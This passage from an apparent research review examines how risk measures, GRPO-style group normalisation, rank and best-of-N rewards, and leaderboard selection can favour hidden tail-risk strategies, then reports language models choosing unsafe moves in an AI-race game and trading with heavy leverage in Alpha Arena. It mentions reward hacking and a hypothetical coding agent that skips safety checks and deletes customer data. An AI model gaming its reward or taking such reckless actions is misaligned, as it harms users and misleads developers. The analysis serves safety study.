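Even a high CVaR level may not stop an agent from gambling if it can borrow without limit. The same four researchers used a more detailed market simulator to train two agents at the 95% level, one with a borrowing limit of 100 and one with no limit (François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing Deep Hedging of Options with Implied Volatility Surface Feedback Information*). The agent with no limit learned to raise its stake after each loss, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, until it had won the money back.

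| | With borrowing limit | Without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Average loss in worst 5% | 1.29 | 1.24 |
| Average loss in worst 1% | 2.50 | 2.62 |
| Average squared loss | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The unrestricted agent did better on the measure it was trained on and worse further into the tail. It looks only about 5% worse in the worst 1% of cases, but this kind of test can greatly understate the danger of doubling up. Suppose a gambler bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after each loss and stops after the first win. A gambler who can afford 20 tosses almost always wins 1, but about once in a million attempts loses all 20 and owes 1,048,575. A sample of 400,000 training runs would have a 68% chance of including no such loss, and CVaR calculated from those runs would then show a guaranteed profit at every level.

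The experiment on CVaR levels included a borrowing limit to prevent this behaviour, so its reassuring result at 85% and above depends on the limit as well as on the choice of risk measure. The training and test paths also came from the same simulator, so the agents had trained on the kinds of crash they later faced. An agent cannot learn to avoid a disaster that never occurs in training, even at a higher CVaR level.

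### Tests with traded options and real prices

A follow-up study, *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025), found no sign of speculation. Its agents hedged a call and a put together, and could trade another option as well as the index. The study compared them with a standard rule that also trades both the other option and the index. For an agent trained on CVaR at 95%, the extra trades had a CVaR of between 1.58 and 1.78, depending on trading costs, so they were far from a statistical arbitrage.

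The researchers reached the same conclusion for an agent trained to minimise squared losses, but their formal test could not have detected speculation in that case, because a squared loss is never below zero and so no trade can score better than doing nothing. More convincing evidence is that the profits on the extra trades were centred on zero or leaned towards losses, and that the agents' option positions were almost uncorrelated with the average profit available from holding the option.

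This study included no agents trained at low CVaR levels, so it does not contradict the earlier one. It also added a penalty during training for any path on which the portfolio fell short by more than its starting value. The risk measures, the penalty or both could explain the absence of speculation.

A low CVaR level also matters less when speculation offers little profit. *Deep Hedging of Green PPAs in Electricity Markets* (2025) trained agents to hedge contracts for renewable power, judging one agent by its worst 5% of outcomes and another by its worst 30%. The two agents chose very similar hedges. All the strategies in the study, including simple ones, had nearly the same average profit, so the second agent had no obviously more profitable bet to take.

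Training data can change an agent's behaviour even when its objective stays the same. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, trained agents with a CVaR objective on S&P 500 prices and option quotes from 1996 to 2017, and tested them on data from 2018 to 2023. The agents learned to favour positions that gain when the index falls. Their average loss in the worst 5% of cases was 3.1% lower than with delta hedging overall and 8.9% lower in volatile, falling markets, but 7–10% higher in rising ones.

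Agents trained on simulated prices with constant volatility and no crashes did not develop this tilt, and they failed to beat delta hedging. This suggests that training on real crashes made the first group more cautious. But the test covers only one historical period, which included the crash of 2020 and the falling market of 2022, so it may have favoured agents with this tilt.

### Trading agents and the Sharpe ratio

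Developers often use the Sharpe ratio to judge agents that trade for profit, but a fund manager can inflate this ratio by selling options. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) argue that training an agent on a single measure like this can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the agent raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. They propose a reward that combines returns with a penalty for losses. They present the warning as motivation for this design, not as an experimental finding.

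The Sharpe ratio can also be misleading when an agent loses money. *SOTA* (2026) describes agents that trade stock options, and compares a version trained only on examples with one that then went through reinforcement learning. When both had access to news, the extra training improved the ratio from −1.25 to −0.16 and reduced the loss from 10.2% to 2.7%. But it also doubled volatility, from about 18% to 36%, and the largest fall from a peak, from about 16% to 32%. When average returns are negative, higher volatility brings the ratio closer to zero. Here, the increase in volatility alone would have moved it from −1.25 to about −0.61.

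Reinforcement learning did not always have this effect. The best version of the system, which did not use news during reinforcement learning, made an 18% profit, and its largest fall was 9%.

In *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning*, Lucius, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained an agent by rewarding it for profit after trading costs. They checked it at regular intervals during training and kept the version with the highest Sharpe ratio on data from 2018 and 2019. That version showed no obvious sign of taking hidden tail risks. It could trade only an index fund, within a fixed limit, and it did best when markets were volatile.

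The chosen agent's Sharpe ratio was 0.77 on the data used to choose it and 0.50 on later data. Some decline is normal after picking the best of several versions. Even 0.50 may be too high, because the researchers also considered results from the later period when they decided how often the agent should trade.

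## Training and selecting AI agents by rank

The hedging agents trained on a fixed objective, so an agent's reward did not depend on how other attempts turned out. Developers of language models often use relative rewards instead. They have a model attempt the same task several times, compare the attempts and make the better ones more likely. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, call this the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning.

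Only some relative rewards depend on the size of a loss. The illustrative calculations below apply published formulas to the opening section's safe policy, which always earns 1.00, and its tail policy, which earns 1.05 with probability 99% and otherwise loses 100. The calculations are not from the cited papers.

### Dividing by the spread

The standard method, which the opening section described in words, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *F-GRPO* credits it to Shao and colleagues (2024). In a group of N rollouts, rollout i receives the score

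(Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

where Rᵢ is the rollout's reward, and R̄ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

*GradAlign* (2026) shows that if each reward depends only on its own rollout, subtracting the average multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N but leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by σ can change the direction, because it removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight rollouts follow the safe policy and one follows the tail policy. The tail rollout scores √7, or about +2.65, if it earns its usual 1.05, and about −2.65 if it loses 100. A gain of 0.05 over the safe policy therefore counts as much as a loss of 101, and the gain happens 99 times as often.

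One disaster among N otherwise equal rollouts always scores −√(N − 1), whether the loss is 100 or 100 million. The same result follows from a formula in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), which gives a failed rollout a score of about −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) when a share ρ of rollouts pass. The penalty does grow as failures become rarer, from −2.65 for one in eight to −7.94 for one in 64. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how failures receive larger negative scores as a model improves during training and fails less often.

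The table shows the total score of the four tail rollouts in a group that also has four safe ones.

| Score | No disaster (96% of groups) | One disaster (4% of groups) | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.10 | −50.4 | −1.9 |
| GRPO, which also divides by σ | +4.0 | −1.5 | +3.8 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes training move towards the tail policy instead of the safe one, although the tail policy earns only about 0.04 on average. The standard deviation is 0.025 in a group without a disaster and about 33 in a group with one, so the division makes the small gain 40 times larger and the large loss about 33 times smaller.

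On plain rewards, the tail policy is worth choosing only if disasters occur less than about once in 2,000 rollouts, but in an evenly split group of eight, its average GRPO score stays positive until disasters occur in about one in four tail rollouts.

Real rewards also vary for harmless reasons, which weakens the effect. If this random variation had a standard deviation above about 1.65 (33 times the tail policy's usual advantage) in all eight rollouts, the average GRPO score would penalize the tail policy instead of rewarding it.

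The distortion also disappears when a task has only two possible rewards, pass and fail. *GradAlign* proves that GRPO then moves in the right direction on each problem, and shows that this can fail with three actions that earn 0, 1 and 3. If the model chooses each action equally often, the middle action's reward is slightly below average, so the action should become less likely. But with two rollouts per group, dividing by σ keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, and the expected update leaves the middle action's probability unchanged. In such two-rollout comparisons, the tail policy would earn more than the safe one 99% of the time.

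GRPO is often used for mathematics with pass/fail rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards made little difference in that setting, but that removing the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy. In *GDPO* (2026), however, a model learning to use software tools under several rewards never learned the required format without the division.

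### Forecasts that are too confident

A consistently overconfident forecaster follows a mild form of hidden tail strategy. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. A forecast of 99% scores −0.01 if the event happens and −4.61 if it does not. The 99% forecast does better nine times in ten, but its average score is −0.47, compared with −0.33 for the honest forecast of 90%.

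In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models on this reward. In their first experiment, a very simple model answered 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. Under GRPO, the model learned to answer 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above one half. When they removed the division by σ, its forecasts closely matched the true probabilities.

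They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a particular feature of a cell. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points with the division and 4 without it. Its accuracy, measured only by whether its probability fell on the correct side of 50%, was almost the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

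All the forecasts in a group are scored on the same outcome. When an unlikely outcome occurs, confident forecasts lose heavily and the group's rewards spread out, so dividing by their spread, σ, reduces the penalty. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect for questions with any number of outcomes. In large groups, GRPO pushes the forecast for each outcome k towards a probability proportional to qₖ/σₖ, where qₖ is the outcome's true probability and σₖ is the spread of the group's rewards when it occurs. For example, if one of two outcomes has a 10% chance and produces five times the spread of the other, GRPO pushes its forecast towards about 2%.

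Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that searched the news before forecasting real events. The division made the model's probability forecasts progressively worse during training but had no significant effect on how often its top choice was right. The forecasts became too extreme in these runs, though in theory the distortion can also make them too cautious.

These experiments are the closest test of the arithmetic above. They show that the division can lead a real language model to accept occasional large penalties in exchange for frequent small gains. Both papers treat this as a problem of calibration, not of tail risk. The penalties were also fairly common and limited in size, unlike a disaster that occurs once in a hundred attempts and brings a penalty a hundred times the usual reward.

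### Judges that rank attempts

No program can check whether a travel plan or research report is correct, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that such a judge may give several good attempts nearly the same score, with random errors as large as the real differences between them. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then magnifies those errors. The researchers' method, ArenaRL, has the judge compare attempts in pairs and rewards each attempt according to its rank.

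The table compares five ways of ranking eight attempts at a travel-planning task. The last column shows how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers.

| Scheme | How it works | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Every pair meets | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | A first round sets the seeds, then losers drop out | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | An attempt drops out after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
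| Swiss system | Attempts with equal records meet | 12 | 28.3% |
| Anchor | Each attempt meets one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |

Zhang and colleagues chose seeded single elimination, which did almost as well as the full round robin with half the comparisons. If the best attempt has rank 0 and the worst has rank N − 1, each attempt receives

reward = 1 − rank/(N − 1)

ArenaRL then applies the GRPO formula to these rewards. The last-placed attempt always gets zero, however bad it was.

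If the judge ranked attempts purely by their results, this reward would favour the tail policy even in most groups where a disaster happened. With four safe and four tail attempts and one disaster, the other three tail attempts take the top three places. The tail attempts' combined score is still +1.7, because the three high places outweigh the one last place. Over all groups, their combined score averages +3.4. Removing the division by σ would not help here, because ranks don't reflect the size of the loss.

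In the reported results, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ArenaRL won 41.8% of comparisons on travel planning, against 16.4% for a version trained with GRPO on individual scores. On research tasks, it won 64.3% against 25.2%, counting only the cases in which each model produced a valid answer. Ranking may not explain the whole difference, because ArenaRL's judge also saw the agent's reasoning and use of tools, while the judge for the GRPO version saw only the final answer.

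*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores attempts through repeated knockout tournaments. It shuffles eight attempts into small groups, and a judge picks the winners, which each receive a point and go on to the next round. After several tournaments, it rescales the points so that the lowest total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds a reward for correct formatting and applies GRPO. An attempt that loses its first match gets no points from that tournament, whether it was slightly worse than its opponent or disastrous.

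Yang and colleagues' best version scored 55.1 on a test of long research reports, compared with 50.6 for a model rewarded for its win rate in pairwise comparisons and 50.7 for the best model trained on individual scores. The method was sensitive to its settings, and four of its ten versions scored below both of those models. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded these results, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge, although they report that the method also worked with other judges.

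Rewards of this kind make training a true tournament. Gao and colleagues prove that when an attempt's reward depends on the rest of its group, GRPO trains the model to produce attempts that beat the others, and even rewards an attempt for lowering the others' scores. When the reward is a win rate, the total reward in a group is constant, because every win is another attempt's loss. Training can therefore push a model towards whatever beats its current attempts without raising any overall measure of quality.

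Gao and colleagues also showed that this incentive can change a model's behaviour. They rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for matching the spread of human answers to opinion questions and penalised it for repeating another answer in the group. When trained using GRPO with two attempts per question, the model settled on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, which credited each answer with its effect on the whole group, reduced the error to 0.08.

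Relative rewards can also make deterioration harder to notice. Yang and colleagues warn that their tournament reward does not show whether training is working, because the opponents change as the model does. If every attempt in a group followed the tail policy, the average rank reward would still be one half. A high win rate can hide poor results on some tasks. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) found that some training methods produced models that won on easy prompts but did much worse on their weakest prompts.

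### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Developers may also train a model for use when someone will keep only its best attempt. For pass/fail tasks, they can maximise *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For graded tasks, the equivalent is *max@k*, the average reward of the best of k attempts. *Best-of-N* means generating N attempts and using the one with the highest reward.

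Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive a weight for each attempt in best-of-N training. If a share u of the model's attempts would score lower, the weight is approximately

N·u^(N − 1)

When N is 8, an attempt near the top has a weight of almost 8, the median attempt has a weight of 0.06, and an attempt at the tenth percentile has a weight of less than a millionth. The best tenth of attempts get 57% of the total weight, and the worst half get 0.4%. Disasters therefore have almost no influence on training unless they are common.

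Under max@8, the safe policy scores 1.00 and the tail policy 1.05, because at least one of eight tail attempts almost always avoids disaster. The long shot in the opening section, which usually earns 0.95 and occasionally 5.95, scores 1.34. Best-of-N training thus rewards long shots most strongly, as winner-take-all contests do, but it also makes a policy with frequent disasters look good. The tail policy beats the safe one if disasters occur in fewer than 2.2% of attempts under max@2, or fewer than 39% under max@8.

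Rewarding a model for the best of its k attempts makes sense in mathematics and programming, where a checker can easily discard wrong answers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates the effect with a model that picks a number with some random error. The reward rises as the number approaches 1 but drops to zero above 1. As k increases, the best policy aims closer to 1 and becomes "more risk tolerant", because one attempt just below 1 is enough and overshoots don't reduce the reward.

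They also trained Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems. Training for the best of eight attempts lowered the model's success rate on a single attempt from 22.2% to 20.7%, but raised its chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) developed a less noisy way to train on the same objective and reported further gains in mathematics.

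Some researchers openly seek risk to make a model explore. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary training can trap a model in familiar but mediocre solutions. They replace the average reward with

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward and β sets the appetite for risk. Near zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the highest possible reward. In a simple test with 100 actions, a model that started near an action worth 0.6 stayed there under ordinary training, but found the best action, worth 1.0, when β was 4 or more. With β set to 1, the formula values the tail policy at 1.04 and the safe one at 1.00. A loss of 100 adds almost nothing to the average of e^R, so a larger loss would hardly change the result.

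In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) combine the best-of-k objectives for every value of k. The "tail" in the title refers to rare successes rather than rare losses. A model trained with their method learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where ordinary methods failed. The method is defined for rewards between 0 and 1, so the worst possible result is penalized no more than any other result that scores 0. This floor acts like limited liability if an attempt can do harm that the reward doesn't measure.

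Ignoring bad attempts is justified only if the developer can discard them. If an agent writes eight computer programs, its developer can keep the best and delete the other seven. But if it makes eight real investments or changes eight customers' files, every attempt has consequences, and rewarding only the best attempt ignores the consequences of the rest.

### Keeping the top scorers

Selection alone can also favour tail risk. Suppose a developer tests 90 safe agents and 10 tail agents for 20 rounds and ranks them by total reward. Each tail agent has an 82% chance of avoiding disaster, so about eight of the ten finish with 21.00 each and rank above the safe agents, which finish with 20.00. If the developer keeps the top ten and makes ten copies of each, the next generation has about 82 tail agents. About 67 of those will avoid disaster in the next test and take all ten top places.

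The developer's data would usually contain evidence against the tail strategy. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the original ten tail agents suffers a disaster, and the ten together average only about 0.8 over the 20 rounds. But the developer discards the agents that would provide this evidence, much as hedge fund databases used to drop funds that had closed. Averaging the results of all agents with the same strategy would reveal the problem, if the developer knew which agents those were.

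Lengthening the test helps, but slowly. After 100 rounds, between three and four of the ten tail agents would still be unscathed on average, and it takes about 230 rounds to bring that average below one.

*Population-based training* repeats this kind of selection. Developers train many agents at once and regularly replace the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. The altered copies add new strategies, so tail agents can emerge and be selected even if the developer starts with none. Public leaderboards can have a similar effect if developers keep the versions that rank highest and users adopt the leading models.

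Ratings based on wins also ignore the size of a loss. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) uses Elo ratings, best known from chess, to rank simulated racing agents and select opponents during training. An agent gains more points for beating a stronger opponent, and the highest-rated agents compete in a final arena. Under the standard Elo formula, a policy that wins 99% of its matches against another ends up rated about 800 points higher, so the tail policy would rank far above the safe one.

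### Reasons the prediction could fail

In most current training tasks, an agent cannot take this kind of risk. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem scores zero, and a program that fails its tests does no damage. Pass/fail rewards also give the tail policy no extra credit for earning 1.05 instead of 1.00. Its disasters count as failures, so it passes 99% of the time while the safe policy always passes, and training favours the safe policy.

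That protection disappears if recklessness raises the pass rate. Suppose a careful programming agent completes 90% of its tasks, and one that skips safety checks completes 92% but deletes a customer's data in another 1%. If deleting data earns the same reward as an ordinary failure, training favours the reckless agent. An agent trained on tasks without disasters may also not learn the caution it will need later.

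A judge that sees how an agent worked can mark down a dangerous plan even when it happens to succeed. The calculation above assumes that attempts are ranked purely by results, which may not be true of ArenaRL, because its judge also checks the logic of the agent's reasoning and the precision of its tool use. But the judge can only mark down dangers it can see, and a language model could miss a risk spread across a long record of individually reasonable actions, much as an investor could miss the crash risk in Lo's second imaginary fund.

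Other parts of training may make a model more cautious. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harm before or alongside training on agent tasks. ArenaRL also penalises a model for moving too far from its starting version, which would preserve some caution if the starting version was cautious. The amount preserved would depend on how strong the penalty is and how often training rewards risky choices.

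No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction directly by offering language models a hidden tail strategy during training and comparing these rewards. Researchers could do so with the bet in the running example by training copies of one model, each on either plain rewards, GRPO scores, ranks or best-of-N, with enough rounds for disasters to occur. They would then measure how often each copy took the bet.

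## Language models in a simulated race and in trading contests

An operator can put a language model in a contest by telling it that a rival is ahead or by showing it a leaderboard. Researchers have used a simulated technology race to test whether models take more risk when they trail, as some studies found in mutual funds that were behind at mid-year. Public trading contests offer a rougher test with real money.

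### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game in which two players each run a company developing a technology. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns the player 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival does. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averages nine rounds. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

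Unsafe moves also build up a risk of a setback. A player's chance of suffering one is

maximum risk × (Unsafe moves / all moves)

where the maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Only a player who wins or ties faces this risk, and a setback wipes out that player's entire payoff from the race. A losing player keeps the small payments from each round.

The table applies these rules to players who make the same move in every round. It gives the first-named player's average payoff.

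| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, players who make the same move every round do better with Unsafe, whether their rival always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, they do best by matching their rival. Players who can vary their moves have another incentive to play Unsafe, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that one move raises the average payoff from 59 to about 99, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

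A trailing player also has a reason to choose Unsafe apart from panic or pride. A player who is certain to lose gains 1.4 from each Unsafe move and will never face the setback. Each Unsafe move also earns a certain winner 1.4, but loses them about 7 on average in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%. The trailing player is in a similar position to the owners of an insolvent bank, who have nothing left to lose.

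However, the game models tail risk only loosely. A setback is far from rare when the maximum is 60% or 90%, and the player who took the risk bears all of the loss.

### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Before collecting data, they preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how they would race. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, a condition the researchers added later.

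In the exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen it. This fits the payoffs at the higher risk levels, where a player who expects more Unsafe moves from a rival does better by choosing Unsafe too.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests. In the most detailed regression, each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about 34%, but this estimate applies only when both players had just played Safe. It was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After playing Unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe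 again than players who were behind. A simpler regression with one overall effect of position also linked being ahead to more Unsafe moves, though not significantly at the 5% level.

Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it could not measure how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Some people would presumably have chosen the faster, better-paid option even with only a time limit and no rival.

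### How language models played

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%.

The models differed widely in how they responded to risk, which these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is roughly what the payoffs in the table favour. Gemini-3-Flash went from 100% Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% to 54% at 90%. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% at every level. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the common patterns of play the researchers identified.

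To study rank, the researchers ran races with three to five players, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. In some races the prompt also included a *persona*, a description of the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe.

| Model and persona | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
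| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-taking | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano without a persona took more risk when it was behind, as the falling-behind account predicts, but with a risk-taking persona it took more risk when it was ahead. GPT-5.4-nano's risk-taking hardly changed with its rank.

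Neither pattern in GPT-5-nano shows that rank changed its choices, because the researchers did not assign ranks at random. Unsafe moves bring faster progress, so a player that often chooses them is more likely to become the leader. Pham and colleagues think this explains why leaders looked more reckless under the risk-taking persona.

A similar problem could have produced the opposite pattern in races without a persona. The leading group includes tied players, so it contains everyone in the first round and in any race where all players keep choosing Safe. A player can be last only if its rivals have made more Unsafe moves. Every last-place decision therefore comes from a race in which others had already taken risks, and GPT-5-nano may have been reacting to those moves or to something else about those races. Starting the players at random positions would help separate these explanations.

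Personas had a much larger effect than rank. Moving from the most cautious persona to the most risk-taking one raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5-nano without a persona, the gap in that share between first and last place was 13 points. An operator may therefore influence a model's risk-taking far more by describing a company as bold than by saying it is losing.

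### Whether the models understood the game

An Unsafe move from last place is an attempt to catch up only if the model understands how its moves affect the race. To test this understanding, Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, questions about the game and scored 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall the rules | 97% |
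| Work out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could repeat the rules but often could not apply them. A model like this might choose Unsafe because the prompt mentions a race, without working out whether the move would help.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of the seven models in the main comparison. Claude Opus 5 and the other newer models may well track the game better, and Opus 5's sharp response to risk suggests that it at least took the stated risk into account. But the audit did not cover these models, so it neither confirms nor rules out a strategic explanation of their play.

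Changes to the prompt that left the game the same also affected the results. When the prompt included correct calculations of what each move would do in the current round, Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In another test, on Qwen, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the game in several different stories. The choice of story changed the model's behaviour when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time.

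Dangerous actions matter whether or not a model understands them. But if a model's choices depend on labels and stories, its behaviour in this race is a poor guide to what it would do with a company's money or computer systems, even if it were just as far behind there.

### Alpha Arena's first season

Alpha Arena is a series of contests in which language models trade publicly with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which the start-up ran in October and early November 2025. Six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency *perpetual futures*, contracts without an end date that let a trader bet on prices rising or falling. Traders can use *leverage* to hold a position larger than the money behind it. At a leverage of 20, a trader can hold a $20,000 position with $1,000, and a 5% price move in the wrong direction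 loses the full $1,000.

Nof1 told the models to maximise profit. Every two or three minutes, they received market prices and details of their own money, positions and returns. Nof1 also showed them their Sharpe ratio to discourage excessive risk. The example prompts it published contain no rankings or results from other models, but it kept the general instructions private. Although spectators saw the first season as a contest, nothing published indicates that the models knew how they compared with their rivals.

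Reports of the final results differ. The table compares returns calculated from the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* with the figures in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). ForkLog attributes the balances to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

| Model | ForkLog | Sina |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
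| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42% | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −58% | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −46% | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −59% | −63% |

Both sources report that the same two models made money and the other four lost at least 30%. The rankings could change quickly. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reports that at one point before the end, DeepSeek was leading with a gain of 46% and GPT-5 had lost 75%. DeepSeek then lost more than a quarter of its account, while GPT-5 increased its remaining balance by about half or more.

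In one trade that Nof1 documented, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth about $10,300 and bought about $67,000 of bitcoin futures at a leverage of 20. It set an order to sell if the price fell 1.5% below what it had paid, so its planned loss was about a tenth of the account. Sixteen hours later, the account had grown to about $12,300, and its three positions were together worth $91,000. A 1% fall in all three coins would then have cost the model more than 7% of its account.

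Nof1 had encouraged bets of this size, so they shouldn't be attributed to competition. In early tests the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage and changing the prompt to favour fewer, larger positions, with the size of each bet tied to the model's stated confidence. Qwen3-Max regularly reported the most confidence and took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's. The models' stated confidence had no apparent connection with their performance.

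Qwen's victory is still relevant to selection, because a contest with a single winner favours models whose results vary widely. A user who chose a trading model from the final ranking would have picked the one that made the biggest bets, whether or not it had any skill.

### Showing models the leaderboard

The next contest, known as Season 1.5, did show some models their rank. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models each received $10,000 in each of four competitions and traded American technology stocks for two weeks. ForkLog describes how the competitions differed:

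- *New Baseline* gave models market news and a memory of earlier events.
- *Monk Mode* emphasised protecting capital and managing risk.
- *Situational Awareness* let models follow their rivals' results and their own rank.
- *Max Leverage* required high leverage in every trade.

Sina's account of the last one differs slightly. It says that Nof1 removed the limit on leverage, but not that the models had to use more. If the instructions did require high leverage, the losses would show how well the models followed instructions, not whether they chose to gamble.

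The models lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. Grok 4.20 performed best, in the competition that showed models their rank. Sina reports that it gained 34.59% there and 12.11% across all four competitions. If the second figure is an average of four equal accounts, Grok gained about 5% on average in the other three.

Luck could produce a gap like this. If all 32 results were drawn independently from one bell curve, centred on a loss of a third and wide enough for six to show a profit, the best would be a gain of about 44% on average, higher than Grok's. Accounts run by the same model are probably not independent, and with only eight independent results the expected best would be a gain of about 20%. Grok's result falls between these figures, so it is weak evidence that seeing the leaderboard helped.

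A student project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, reports that Situational Awareness not only showed models a leaderboard but also gave them the goal of becoming number one instead of pursuing long-term growth. A model that took larger risks under those instructions might have been following the new goal, and might have done the same without seeing its rank.

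Grok made 158 trades in this competition, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. Trading less doesn't necessarily mean taking less risk, since one large position can be more dangerous than a thousand small ones. Sina notes that we can't tell from the contest whether Grok traded less because it had seen its rivals' results or because of market conditions.

The four competitions are also hard to compare because the models were sensitive to wording. In Nof1's early tests, several models misread prices listed from newest to oldest, even when the prompt explained the order. Models also made inconsistent decisions when "free collateral" and "available cash" were used for the same thing. Adding a leaderboard gives a model more text to misread, so its trades could change for reasons unrelated to rank.

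A better test would run many copies of one model in the same market at the same time, with the same goal, and randomly tell each copy that it was first, in the middle or last. Researchers could then compare bet sizes across these groups. They could also compare a contest that rewards only the winner with one that eliminates only the worst performer.

### What a few weeks can reveal about tail risk

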